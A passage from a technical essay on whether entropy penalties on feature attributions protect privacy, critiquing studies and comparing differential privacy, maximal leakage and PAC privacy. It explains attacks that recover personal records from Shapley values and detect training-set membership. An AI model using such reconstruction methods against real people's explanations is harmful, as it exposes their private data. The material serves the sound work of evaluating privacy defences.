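| 3 | Entropy penalty | 6.60 | 0.0565 | 0.417 | 0.399 | 0.290 | 0.153 |
| 3 | No defence | 6.58 | 0.0573 | 0.432 | 0.479 | 0.347 | 0.180 |
| 3 | Private training | 5.57 | 0.1895 | 0.370 | 0.716 | 0.606 | 0.136 |

The penalty made a clear difference to entropy only in House 2. An entropy of H bits is what 2^H equal shares would give. If the figures are in bits, importance in House 2 was spread as if over 75 equal shares instead of 40. In House 1 the change was from 63 to 65, and in House 3 from 96 to 97. Sharma and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences that small could come from the random starting point of training. (Nine appliances alone could give at most 3.2 bits, so each explanation must cover more inputs than that, presumably every appliance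 at every hour of a window.)

Compared with no defence, the penalty raised the forecast error by about 11% in Houses 1 and 2 and lowered it by 15% in House 3. Sharma and colleagues write that their method "consistently outperforms both in privacy preservation and predictive accuracy", but the undefended model forecast more accurately in Houses 1 and 2, and the privately trained model did so in Houses 2 and 3.

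On the privacy measures, the paper mentions one exception, the similarity score in House 1, where the privately trained model did better. It doesn't mention a second, in House 3, where the undefended model has the higher divergence. The paper also says that private training modestly increased entropy compared with no defence, but its table shows a drop of 0.7 to 1.0 in every house. It may be referring to a separate entropy for each appliance, which it plots but does not define. It also claims that the explanations stay faithful to the model, but reports no measure of faithfulness.

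### What the five measures compare

Sharma and colleagues report only average scores, not how often an attacker would correctly identify an hour as training data, and it is not clear that the lower similarity they prefer is safer. Suppose the explanations of training hours have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another. If the explanations of test hours also have a similarity of 0.6 to those of training hours, an attacker can't tell the two groups apart. If that similarity is only 0.1, the attacker can separate them easily, yet the lower score would count as better privacy. The risk depends on the gap between the scores for training and test hours, but the table gives only the scores for test hours.

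The test hours also come from later months than the training hours. In House 1, training data runs from October 2013 to early March 2015 and test data from then until July, so the explanations might differ because people use less heating and lighting in summer. The stated threat is an attacker who finds out whether a household was in the training set, but each model was trained and tested on only one household, so there was no outside household to compare it with.

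Four of the five measures need explanations of training records for comparison. Sharma and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the training data, but they don't say how the attacker would know which explanations belong to training records.

The penalty trains the model to increase the remaining measure, entropy, so a higher value shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence of privacy. Flattening the attributions can also lower the rank measures by itself, because tiny differences decide the order when all features have nearly equal importance.

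None of the measures tests whether an explanation reveals when people cook or sleep, which is the harm that motivates the method. A direct test would have an attacker guess from the attributions whether the kettle was on at a given hour and compare the guesses with the appliance readings.

The results for private training are the clearest sign that the measures are flawed. In every house, the privately trained model, the only one with formal protection, came last on entropy, divergence and both rank measures, behind even a model with no protection. Sharma and colleagues give no ε, so the formal protection may have been weak, but it is hard to see how noise in training could have made the training records easier to identify.

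The paper describes the privately trained model's SHAP values as mostly near zero, apart from a few spikes late in the day, which may explain the low entropy. Attribution entropy ignores overall size, so a list of tiny numbers with one larger number counts as concentrated, even if the whole list reveals very little.

Gul and Homayounvala have since cited the entropy penalty as a defence, but they did not test it.

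### Earlier penalties on confident predictions

Entropy penalties on a model's predictions are older than those on attributions, and researchers have tested them with real attacks. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the entropy of those probabilities is low when the model is confident. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) penalized low entropy during training. One version applied the penalty only when entropy fell below a threshold. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data, and the error on handwritten digits fell from 1.28% to 1.17%.

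Prediction confidence also reveals which records a model trained on, because models tend to be more confident about those records. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) tried raising the entropy of predictions after training. At the strongest setting listed, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 84% on shopping records and from 83% to 76% on hospital stays. An ordinary penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting, lowered the attack's accuracy further, to 77% and 66%, and made the models slightly more accurate. Sharma and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary weight penalty, so any reduction in leakage could come from less overfitting rather than flatter attributions.

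*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2023) presents HAMP, a defence that trains on softened labels, such as 60% instead of 100% for the right answer, adds an entropy penalty on predictions, and replaces the probabilities it releases with low-confidence ones in the same order. On Purchase-100, HAMP nearly closed the gap in average prediction entropy between members and non-members. The undefended model's entropy was 0.389 for members and 0.576 for non-members, compared with 4.485 and 4.490 after training with HAMP. Across five datasets, the best attack's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 13.48% to 0.8% on average, while accuracy fell by only 0.46 points. The attackers knew about the defence and trained their shadow models with it.

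HAMP still failed a harder test, in which Aerni and colleagues ignored the released probabilities and checked whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image. The attack targeted mislabelled images, which a model can get "right" only by memorising them. Its true-positive rate was 28.5%, compared with 2.1% for a standard attack on ordinary images. They also tested RelaxLoss, which is closer in form to the entropy penalty because it holds a batch average, that of the training loss, near a target. Against RelaxLoss, the true-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 74.1%. Against DP-SGD, it was 2.7% on the hardest images at similar model accuracy, although DP-SGD used so little noise that its ε was in the thousands, too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

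### TIER, a penalty on unstable confidence

Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, a separate project from the entropy penalty, also add a term to the training loss to make explanations safer. They designed it against the attack by Liu and colleagues, which alters an image's important regions and tracks how the model's confidence falls. During training, their software finds the pixels with the largest gradients, masks the top 5, 10 and 20% of them, and runs the model again. The loss is

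loss = classification error + λ × (shift + β × variance)

where the shift is how far masking moves the predicted probabilities, and the variance is how much the drop in confidence differs between images in a batch. A model whose confidence barely changes when its most important pixels disappear can't be relying on just a few of them, so TIER may flatten attributions as a side effect. Sharma, Fok and Thing don't report attribution entropy.

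Their test includes an attack that identifies members, which the test on the three houses does not. The table gives the attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members for seven explanation methods. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images, and OpenForensics is a set of images of real and forged faces.

| Dataset | Model accuracy, no defence | Model accuracy, TIER | Attack accuracy, no defence | Attack accuracy, TIER |
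|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 42% | 79–87% | 58–60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 77% | 62–66% | 53–56% |
| CINIC-10 | 63% | 62% | 71–74% | 53–56% |
| GTSRB | 75% | 74% | 78–84% | 52–54% |
| OpenForensics | 70% | 67% | 68–70% | 53–55% |

On the traffic signs, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from between 12% and 37% to at most 0.15%. This is much better evidence than a similarity score. However, the explanations got worse by one standard test, as the correlation between a pixel's attribution and its effect on the output fell from at most 0.11 to around zero.

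The comparison with differential privacy is less convincing. Sharma, Fok and Thing used DP-SGD with ε = 100, and their model was only 40% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues reached 88% with DP-SGD on the same kind of images, though with about five times as many images and a much larger ε. On OpenForensics, which has two classes, the privately trained model was right 26% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time, so something other than the noise added by DP-SGD may have reduced its accuracy.

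The attack may also have been too easy to defeat. Sharma, Fok and Thing don't describe training the attacker's shadow model with TIER, so the attack could have relied on signals that the defended model no longer gives. They also trained a second classifier directly on the defended model's members and non-members. This classifier did little better than chance on the traffic signs, but on CIFAR-100 it had an AUC of 0.69, down from 0.90 without the penalty.

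Their other measurements on CIFAR-100 suggest one signal that such a classifier could use. Without the defence, masking 10% of the pixels shifted the predictions more for members (2.6 on their scale) than for non-members (2.2). With TIER, the shifts were far smaller, but non-members had the larger one (0.18 against 0.12). The two groups also overlapped less, with the difference between their distributions growing from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

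If those figures describe single images, a threshold on the shift would distinguish members from non-members correctly about 95% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was only 58%, so the figures may be averages over groups of images. Either way, the penalty reversed the difference between members and non-members at this level of masking but didn't remove it, and an attacker who knows about TIER can look for the reversed pattern.

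## Does a flatter attribution disclose less?

A flatter attribution does not, in general, disclose less. A perfectly flat list of attributions can disclose a person's whole record, while a list with all its importance on one feature can disclose nothing. An entropy penalty might still reduce leakage in models where overfitting concentrates the attributions. This needs to be tested experimentally, because it doesn't follow from the definition of attribution entropy.

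### Two quantities called entropy

Shannon's entropy usually measures how uncertain someone is about an unknown. If a person's income is equally likely to fall in any of 16 bands, an attacker who wants to know the band is missing 4 bits. If a report narrows it down to 4 bands, 2 bits are still missing and the report has disclosed the other 2. For a secret X and a report E,

disclosure = H(X) − H(X | E)

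where H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty beforehand and H(X | E) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the report.

Attribution entropy applies the same formula to the shares of importance in one explanation, treating them as if they were probabilities. Ben's 0.85, for example, is income's share of his explanation, not a probability. High attribution entropy means that importance is spread over many features. It doesn't measure the attacker's uncertainty, which depends on how many different people could have received the same report.

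Lowering an entropy can also protect someone. Luo and colleagues show that the information a Shapley value carries about its feature is roughly the entropy of that value across people, so they tried to reduce that entropy. Sharma and colleagues try to increase the entropy across features. The two aims are compatible. If every applicant received the list (2, 2, 2, 2), the entropy across features would be at its maximum and the entropy across people would be zero.

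Rounding the Shapley values reduces their entropy across people, but it barely affected Luo and colleagues' neural-network attack because the rounded values can still combine in many ways. With 5 levels for each of the 14 features in the Adult dataset, about six billion combinations are possible. The attacker trains on fewer than 10,000 records, so nearly every record can still have its own combination.

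### A flat list that gives back the record

Take a linear model with four features, each with an average of zero, and weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 4. Somebody's record is (1, 2, 4, 0.5). Each attribution is the weight times the value, so the report reads (2, 2, 2, 2). Every share is 0.25 and the attribution entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. Anyone who knows the weights can divide by them:

(2/2, 2/1, 2/0.5, 2/4) = (1, 2, 4, 0.5)

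If each of the four values was equally likely to be any of 16, the attacker lacked 16 bits of information about the record before reading the report and lacks none afterwards. A person with the record (4, 0, 0, 0) would receive the attribution (8, 0, 0, 0), which has zero entropy and reveals the record just as exactly.

The same model's input gradients are (2, 1, 0.5, 4) for everyone, so they disclose nothing about the person, even though they are less flat, with an entropy of about 1.64 bits.

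The attacker doesn't need to know the weights in advance. Toma and Kikuchi, in *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics*, prove that an attacker can request explanations for their own records and fit a linear formula that turns exact Shapley values back into features. One more record than there are features suffices, so five would be enough here. In a small demonstration with four features, this attack had an average error of 0.00 against a linear regression and 0.54 against a decision tree. On three real datasets, linear regression was again the easiest model to attack. Some error remained when the attacker had few records, because the software estimated the Shapley values by sampling.

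An entropy penalty changes the weights, but dividing an attribution by its weight still reveals the input unless the weight is zero. When the lender cut the weight on income from 1 to 0.1, Ben's income attribution shrank from −17 to −1.7. Dividing −1.7 by 0.1 gives −17 again, which corresponds to an income of £23,000.

The smaller weight does help if the lender rounds its reports. An attribution rounded to one decimal place reveals income to the nearest £100 at the old weight and to the nearest £1,000 at the new one. But the lender could have reached the same entropy by keeping the weight on income unchanged and multiplying the other three weights by ten. The report would then disclose Ben's income as precisely as before, and his other features ten times more precisely.

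Flattening can also expose features that were previously safe. If a model ignores a feature, the feature's attribution is zero for everyone and discloses nothing about it. Once flattening shifts some importance to that feature, the attribution starts to vary with the feature's value.

Results from Luo and colleagues fit this pattern. They built three synthetic datasets with 12 features each, of which 3, 6 or 9 were related to the answer, and attacked a neural network trained on each. Averaged over all 12 features, their reconstruction errors were 0.108 with 3 related features, 0.089 with 6 and 0.061 with 9, so the attacker recovered more of the record when more features were related to the answer.

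Part of that drop also occurred because the extra features were combinations of the same three key features, so an attacker could work some of them out from the others. One feature in the third dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the model's output, and the attacker still recovered it with an error of 0.040. The experiment didn't use an entropy penalty, but it suggests that one could make privacy worse for the person whose record the report explains.

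### A leak that barely changes the entropy

The same problem arises with training records. Suppose a report lists four shares of importance, which are all 0.25 if a certain customer's record was absent from training and (0.251, 0.249, 0.25, 0.25) if it was present. The record's presence lowers the entropy by only about 0.000006 bits, but an attacker who knows both patterns can tell with certainty whether the record was used by checking whether the first share is above 0.25.

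With a target of 2 bits and λ = 0.5, the penalty for this drop in entropy adds less than a ten-billionth to the training loss. Membership can also change a report without changing its entropy. The lists (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) have equal entropy, but an attacker can easily tell them apart.

In practice, an attacker would rarely know both patterns so exactly, and other influences on the model could easily hide a difference of 0.001. But differential privacy has to hold against an attacker who has every record except the target's. Such an attacker could train the model both ways and compare the reports.

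### A concentrated list that discloses nothing

Suppose the report is always (1, 0, 0, 0). Its entropy is zero, the lowest possible, but the attacker learns nothing from it because everyone receives the same report. It satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

Such a report could even be a true explanation. Suppose a regulator sets a lending rule based on income alone, without consulting anyone's records. If the lender reports only each feature's share of the importance, income gets all of it for every applicant. Under Sharma and colleagues' assumption, these concentrated explanations would be a sign of memorisation, although there were no training records to memorise.

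### Why entropy alone gives no ε

Differential privacy compares what the software would release with and without a person's record. Attribution entropy is calculated from a single list of attributions, so it can't limit how different that list would have been without the record. If the software releases exact attributions and they change at all when one record changes, the release can't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε with δ below 1, as with the lender's exact average.

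Requiring a minimum entropy doesn't change this. For any minimum below 2 bits, the shares 0.25 + t, 0.25 − t, 0.25 and 0.25 stay above it if t is small enough, and they still differ from four equal shares. At exactly 2 bits the shares must be equal, but the attributions behind them could still be (2, 2, 2, 2) without a person's record and (1, 1, 1, 1) with it. If the lender publishes only the equal shares, the report is private, but only because it is the same for everyone, like the list that always reads (1, 0, 0, 0). Therefore, even the highest attribution entropy doesn't by itself guarantee any finite ε.

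### What the penalty leaves unprotected

Known attacks use information that attribution entropy ignores. Shokri and colleagues identified members by the small overall size of their attributions. If every member receives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and everyone else receives (1, −1, 1, −1), both lists have maximal entropy, but the attack still separates the two groups perfectly. Gul and Homayounvala gave their attack model 40 SHAP values with their signs. They also gave it the list's norm, variance and largest absolute value, which all grow with the overall size of the attributions.

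Signs alone can be revealing. Asha's attributions of −5, −5, +5 and −5 are as flat as possible, but someone who knows the lender's formula can still tell from the signs that she earns less than average, owes more, has lived at her address for longer and has recently made more credit applications.

The penalty also works on batch averages, although Sharma and colleagues first define it for a single record, as (α − H)². The two versions differ by the variance of the entropies within the batch:

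average of (α − Hᵢ)² = (α − H̄)² + variance of Hᵢ

The version used in training omits the variance term, which would penalise differences between people. The earlier batch, with nine applicants at 1.9 bits and one at 0.9, incurred no penalty, but penalising each record separately would give an average penalty of 0.09. Developers could easily restore the variance term. Even then, training might leave one record with a large penalty if fitting that record reduced prediction error by more.

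Another gap is that the software computes the penalty only on training records, so nothing requires the model to flatten its attributions equally for people outside the training set. If it flattens them more for members, high entropy becomes a sign of membership, and an attacker can reverse the test. Something similar happened with TIER, where masking pixels affected non-members more than members.

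Random initialisation doesn't fill these gaps either. Neural networks start training from random weights, so the same records can produce different attributions from one run to the next. This variation may sometimes hide one person's influence but, like the randomness in LIME, it isn't calibrated to any sensitivity. Training can also remove it. For example, when ordinary gradient descent minimises the squared error of a linear model with no redundant features, it ends at the same weights wherever it starts.

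### When a penalty could still help

The best argument for the penalty is that it might reduce overfitting. A model that memorises a record may rely on the few features that make the record unusual. Penalising concentrated attributions would discourage this and push the model towards patterns that many records share. Less overfitting would also weaken attacks that use the model's error or confidence, even if the attacker never saw an explanation.

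The link between overfitting and leakage is well supported. Shokri and colleagues found that their attack became more accurate the longer a model trained. They also trained networks on synthetic data with 1 to 10,000 features. With up to about 100 features, the size of the gradients had almost no correlation with membership. A correlation appeared with a thousand or more features, where the networks overfitted, and weakened when the networks could no longer fit even their training data. A penalty that reduced overfitting could therefore noticeably reduce leakage in the models that leak most.

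There is less evidence that overfitting concentrates attributions. The closest is an experiment that Sharma, Fok and Thing ran before they designed TIER, in which they masked the most important pixels of CIFAR-100 images. The table shows how far this shifted an undefended model's predictions, on their scale.

| Pixels masked | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
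| 30% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Members' predictions shifted more at every level, and the gap was widest when 20 or 30% of the pixels were missing. Sharma, Fok and Thing conclude that the model relies on brittle, memorised features for its training images. That would fit the argument for the entropy penalty, but the larger shifts may have a simpler explanation. Models tend to be more confident about training images, and a confident prediction can drop further when part of the image is removed. Sharma, Fok and Thing did not measure how concentrated the attributions were.

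Other results suggest that more concentrated attributions can accompany stronger privacy protection. In all three houses that Sharma and colleagues studied, the privately trained model had the most concentrated attributions. Oksuz and colleagues report that *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced membership leakage with a combination of defences that included masking parts of explanations, which can make them more concentrated.

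Reducing overfitting may not help the person whose record is being explained, either, since dropout made Luo and colleagues' attack more accurate.

To test the argument, researchers could first train models without the penalty and compare attribution entropy for members and for new records from the same population. If members don't have lower entropy, the penalty has no membership signal to remove. If members do have lower entropy, researchers should repeat the comparison among records with equally large model errors, because entropy might only reflect the error, which attackers can often exploit without an explanation.

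The researchers would then train models with different strengths of the entropy penalty, alongside models with an ordinary penalty on large weights. They would match the two kinds for accuracy and for the gap between performance on training and new records. If attacks did worse against the models with the entropy penalty, flatness would be protecting members in some way beyond reducing overfitting. If attacks did equally well against both, developers could use the ordinary penalty, which takes less computation and doesn't force the model to spread importance evenly. A separate attack on explained records would show whether any protection for members left applicants like Ben more exposed. Sharma and colleagues made none of these comparisons.

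## Can an entropy penalty be made part of a guarantee?

An entropy penalty can be part of a training procedure that has a privacy guarantee, but it doesn't make the guarantee any stronger. Flat attributions could justify adding less noise to a report, but only if the software enforces the flatness, and enforcing it removes information from the report at least as fast as it reduces the noise. Other kinds of guarantee take into account typical behaviour, which a penalty changes, but they favour explanations that change little when the data changes, whether or not those explanations are flat.

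### Training with the penalty and DP-SGD together

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise, which works because a record normally affects only its own gradient. The penalty that Sharma and colleagues used breaks this condition. With their penalty, record i contributes

gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ − 2λ(α − H̄) × ∇Hᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the prediction error on the record, Hᵢ is its attribution entropy, and ∇ means the derivative with respect to the model's weights. The multiplier 2λ(α − H̄) contains the average entropy of the batch, so every record in the batch affects it.

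Suppose the target α is 1.8 bits, λ is 0.5, and a batch contains 99 applicants with an entropy of 1.805 bits each. The multiplier is −0.005, so the penalty pushes the weights to lower everyone's entropy. If Ben, whose entropy is 0.848 bits, joins the batch, the average falls to 1.795 bits and the multiplier becomes about +0.005, so the penalty now pushes the weights to raise everyone's entropy.

Clipping limits the length of each gᵢ to C, but gᵢ can still reverse direction. When a record's attributions are all close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can completely alter their shares, so ∇Hᵢ can be large enough to dominate gᵢ despite the small multiplier. In the worst case, adding Ben's record reverses all 99 of the other clipped gradients, which changes their sum by 99 × 2C = 198C. His own gradient can add as much as C more. The sensitivity is therefore 199C, but DP-SGD adds only enough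 noise for a sensitivity of C, so the stated ε would be far too low.

*Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, closer together than items that don't match. Each item's error depends on the rest of the batch, so the bound on sensitivity is (2B + 1)C for a batch of size B, or 199C when B is 99. An earlier method clips the gradient of the whole batch once. This lowers the sensitivity to 2C, but the batch's total signal can't exceed C, however many records it contains.

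Li and colleagues instead divide the batch into random groups, compare items only within their group, and clip each group's gradient. One record then affects one group, so the sensitivity is 2C, and the signals from different groups can still add up. Compared with clipping the whole batch's gradient, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points in classifying images and 20 points in matching images to text.

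Groups of about 4 to 16 worked best for contrastive learning, because an item on its own has nothing to be compared with. Attribution entropy needs no comparison, so each group can be a single record. The loss for that record is then

ℓᵢ + λ(α − Hᵢ)²

This is the version Sharma and colleagues first defined. Its gradient depends only on record i and the current weights, so clipping brings the sensitivity back to C, and DP-SGD's usual guarantee holds.

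The reference data can cause the same problem, because changing one record in it alters everyone's entropy. It must therefore be public or have its own ε counted in the total. The total should also cover any tuning of α and λ on the training data.

With these repairs, the ε for training is the same as it would be with λ = 0, because it comes entirely from the clipping and the noise. The penalty can still make the model less accurate, because its gradient is added to the prediction gradient before clipping. Suppose C is 5, a record's prediction gradient has length 5, and its penalty gradient has length 12 at a right angle to it. Their sum has length 13, so clipping scales both by 5/13 and reduces the prediction gradient's length from 5 to about 1.9. Sharma and colleagues compared their penalised model with a privately trained one but never combined the two methods, so they did not measure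 this loss of accuracy.

### Adding less noise to flat attributions

A report that gives ten features' shares of importance needs Laplace noise of scale 2 to protect the explained record at ε = 1. The noise has to cover the largest possible change in the shares, and an entropy penalty only makes large changes rarer. The scale therefore stays at 2 even if a penalised model nearly always gives each feature a share close to 0.1.

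The lender could enforce a limit by clipping every share to between 0.08 and 0.12. Each of the ten shares can then change by at most 0.04, so the sensitivity is 0.4. Two applicants differ by this much if, before clipping, one has eight shares of 0.12 and two of 0.02, while the other has 0.5 for each of those two features and zero for the rest.

Alternatively, the lender could shrink every share p towards 0.1 by reporting 0.08 + 0.2p. The table compares both methods with reporting the original shares, at ε = 1.

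| Shares before noise | Range of one share | Sensitivity | Noise scale | Noise scale ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clipped to 0.08–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Shrunk towards 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Clipping cuts the noise to a fifth but the range of each share to a twenty-fifth, so the report becomes harder to read. Shrinking cuts both to a fifth, so the report is as readable as before. A reader can undo the shrinking by subtracting 0.08 and multiplying by five, but this also multiplies the noise by five.

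The lender could also enforce a minimum attribution entropy. If every report is within η bits of the maximum, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far its shares can be from equal:

sum of |pᵢ − 0.1| ≤ √(2 ln 2 × η)

Two reports can differ by at most twice this amount. A sensitivity of 0.4 therefore requires η = 0.029, which means a minimum entropy of 3.293 bits when the maximum for ten features is 3.322. This bound is valid, so a proof can use an enforced minimum entropy. But every share would then have to lie between 0 and 0.2, and noise of scale 0.4 would still be at least twice that range.

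No other way of flattening the attributions would do much better, because the 23% limit on naming the most important of ten features at ε = 1 applies however the software processes them.

Averages over 5,000 explained records don't require clipping, because their noise already has a scale of only 0.0004. Clipping would reduce that to 0.00008, but a feature with an average share of 0.85 would then appear as 0.12 at most.

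### Using typical behaviour safely

The amount of noise can sometimes depend on the actual data instead of the worst case. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) starts from local sensitivity, the largest change in a computation's output that replacing one record in the dataset at hand could cause.

The median income of 101 customers, with incomes capped at £250,000, has a worst-case sensitivity of £250,000. If 51 customers earn nothing and 50 earn £250,000, replacing one record can move the median from zero to £250,000. In a typical dataset, the median would move only to the next customer's income, perhaps a few hundred pounds away.

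Simply scaling the noise to the local sensitivity is unsafe, because the amount of noise discloses information. If 52 customers earn nothing and the rest earn £250,000, replacing one record can't change the median, so the software adds no noise and releases exactly zero. If only 51 earn nothing, the median is still zero, but the local sensitivity is £250,000 and the software adds a lot of noise. Anyone who sees an answer other than zero knows that 51 customers earn nothing, rather than 52.

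Smooth sensitivity avoids this by also considering other datasets, giving them less weight the more records they change:

S(x) = max over y of [ LS(y) × e^(−β × d(x, y)) ]

Here LS is the local sensitivity, and d(x, y) is the number of records in which datasets x and y differ. Changing one record changes S by a factor of at most e^β, so the noise level itself discloses little. Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if β is at most ε / (2 ln(2/δ)). For 10,001 incomes spaced evenly between zero and £250,000, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the scale is about £550 instead of £250,000.

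This does not reduce the noise for a single explained record. When a dataset has only one record, replacing it can produce any other applicant's record, so the worst case is always one replacement away. With the same ε and δ, S is at least 97% of the worst-case sensitivity, and the factor of two in 2S/ε makes the noise almost twice as large as usual.

Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, introduced an alternative called propose-test-release:

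1. The software proposes a limit on the sensitivity.
2. It counts how many records would have to change before the limit failed, and adds noise to the count. Replacing one record changes the count by at most one, so a little noise is enough.
3. If the noisy count is large, the software releases the answer with noise based on the proposed limit. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

In Dwork and Lei's algorithm for measuring how spread out a dataset is, the noisy count must exceed (ln n)² + 1, which is about 86 for 10,000 records. The δ covers the small chance that an unsafe dataset passes. Smooth sensitivity always gives an answer, but Dwork and Lei point out that one extreme outlier can make its noise enormous. For a single explained record, propose-test-release would nearly always give no answer, because changing that one record can turn it into any other applicant's.

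Either method could in principle protect the training records. If an entropy penalty made models less dependent on individual records, their explanations would need less noise. But the lender would have to work out how the explanations would change after retraining on every dataset close to the real one, which is impractical for a neural network.

Nissim and colleagues offer a way around this, called sample and aggregate. The software repeats the computation on many small random samples of the data, combines the results so that a few samples can't distort the outcome much, and adds noise to the combined result. The noise is small when the samples give similar results. Models that all give income 85% of the importance agree as closely as models that all spread importance evenly, so spreading importance evenly doesn't in itself reduce the noise.

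### Mutual information and maximal leakage

Mutual information is the usual name for H(X) − H(X | E), the average amount that a report E discloses about a secret X. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, use it in a penalty against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs an input from a model's output, such as a face from the name that a face-recognition model assigns to it. Their loss is

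loss = prediction error + λ × I(X; Ŷ)

where I(X; Ŷ) is the mutual information between the input X and the prediction Ŷ. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this equals the entropy of the predictions across people. Training lowers that entropy, so different people receive more similar predictions. For neural networks, Wang and colleagues add randomness to an intermediate layer and penalise the information that passes through it, because the prediction can't contain more.

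The penalty is meant to protect everyone in the population, including people like Ben whose records were never used for training. Wang and colleagues found that inversion worked about equally well on training records and new ones, and differential privacy for the training records is not designed to prevent that. They also found that faces reconstructed from a face-recognition model trained with differential privacy (81.4% accurate) kept many of the person's features, while those from a model trained with their penalty (80.8% accurate) looked almost completely different from the person.

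However, training with this penalty lowers an estimate of the mutual information but doesn't keep the mutual information itself below a stated limit, so it provides no guarantee. The penalty also covers only predictions. Attribution software reads the input again, so a lender whose predictions are only "approved" or "rejected" could still disclose Ben's exact income through his attributions. Luo and colleagues used mutual information to analyse how much Shapley values leak, but not to guarantee a limit.

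Even a guaranteed limit on mutual information could allow a serious leak, because mutual information is an average. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives an example that compares two systems. With a 64-bit secret key, the first system reveals the whole key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, which is 8.2 bits of mutual information. The second always reveals the first nine bits of the key, which is 9 bits of mutual information and so looks worse. But an attacker can guess the whole key at least one time in eight with the first system, and only one time in 2⁵⁵ with the second.

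Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. It considers every secret U that depends on X, and finds the largest factor by which the release improves the attacker's chance of guessing one:

leakage = log₂ of the maximum over U of [ P(guess U with E) / P(guess U without E) ]

A leakage of 2 bits means that no secret becomes more than four times as easy to guess. If the software adds no randomness, the leakage is log₂ of the number of different reports it can produce.

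Enforced flatness helps by this measure. If the lender rounds ten shares to the nearest hundredth, with the rounded shares adding up to one, about 4.3 trillion reports are possible and the leakage is about 42 bits. If it first clips each share to between 0.08 and 0.12, at most 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) reports are possible, so the leakage is at most about 23 bits. That bound still allows some secret to become almost ten million times easier to guess. A lender that chose from four standard reports, such as "income too low", would limit the leakage to 2 bits without flattening anything.

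Maximal leakage covers the worst case over secrets but averages over reports, so a rare report can still reveal a secret completely. If one of the four standard reports goes only to applicants with a certain illness, anyone who sees it learns the diagnosis. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) therefore classifies maximal leakage as an average-case measure and pointwise maximal leakage as a worst-case one. Issa and colleagues developed maximal leakage for accidental signals, such as the timing of keystrokes, rather than for explanations.

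### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, define privacy by what an attacker fails to do. The data comes from a known distribution, and the guarantee is that no attacker who sees the release can succeed at a specified task with more than a stated probability. The task might be to recover somebody's income to within £1,000, or to work out whether a customer's record was used for training. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.)

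To set the noise, the software repeats the whole computation on many random draws of the data and measures how much the output varies. If it then adds Gaussian noise to a single number, the mutual information is at most

½ ln(1 + output variance / noise variance)

and the attacker's chance of success rises by at most the square root of half that amount.

Suppose the lender trains its formula on a random half of its customers. It repeats this many times and finds that Ben's income attribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 point limits the mutual information to 0.11. An attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular customer was in the chosen half rises from 50% to at most 74%. Ben would still see that his income lowered his score by about 17 points.

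Typical stability does reduce the noise needed here. If an entropy penalty made explanations vary less from one draw to the next, they would need less noise, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure this variation. Making explanations flatter would again not reduce the noise by itself.

The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it is an average over the random draws. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which half of the customers the lender drew, though the attacker may know all the customers and the method. Differential privacy covers an attacker who knows every record except one. The guarantee doesn't make Ben's application easier to protect, because the noise would have to hide the variation between applicants.

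Xiao and Devadas apply their method to averages, samples of data and trained models. The method treats the software as a black box, so it could also handle explanations. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) refines how the method sets the noise by requiring a minimum amount of uncertainty to remain after the release.

### Metric differential privacy

Metric differential privacy makes similar records hard to tell apart while allowing a release to distinguish very different ones. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) uses it for apps that need a person's approximate location. For any two records x and x′, it requires

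Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

where d is a chosen measure of distance. As *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015) notes, ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which d counts the records that differ. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) has people add the noise to their own data before sending it, which is the closest match to protecting an explained record.

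Suppose the lender measures distance in thousands of pounds of income and chooses ε = 0.2. Ben's income attribution then needs Laplace noise of scale 5, which has a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with about 707 points under ordinary local differential privacy at ε = 0.5. About three times out of four, Ben's −17 would be reported as a value between −24 and −10, so he could still see that his low income counted against him.

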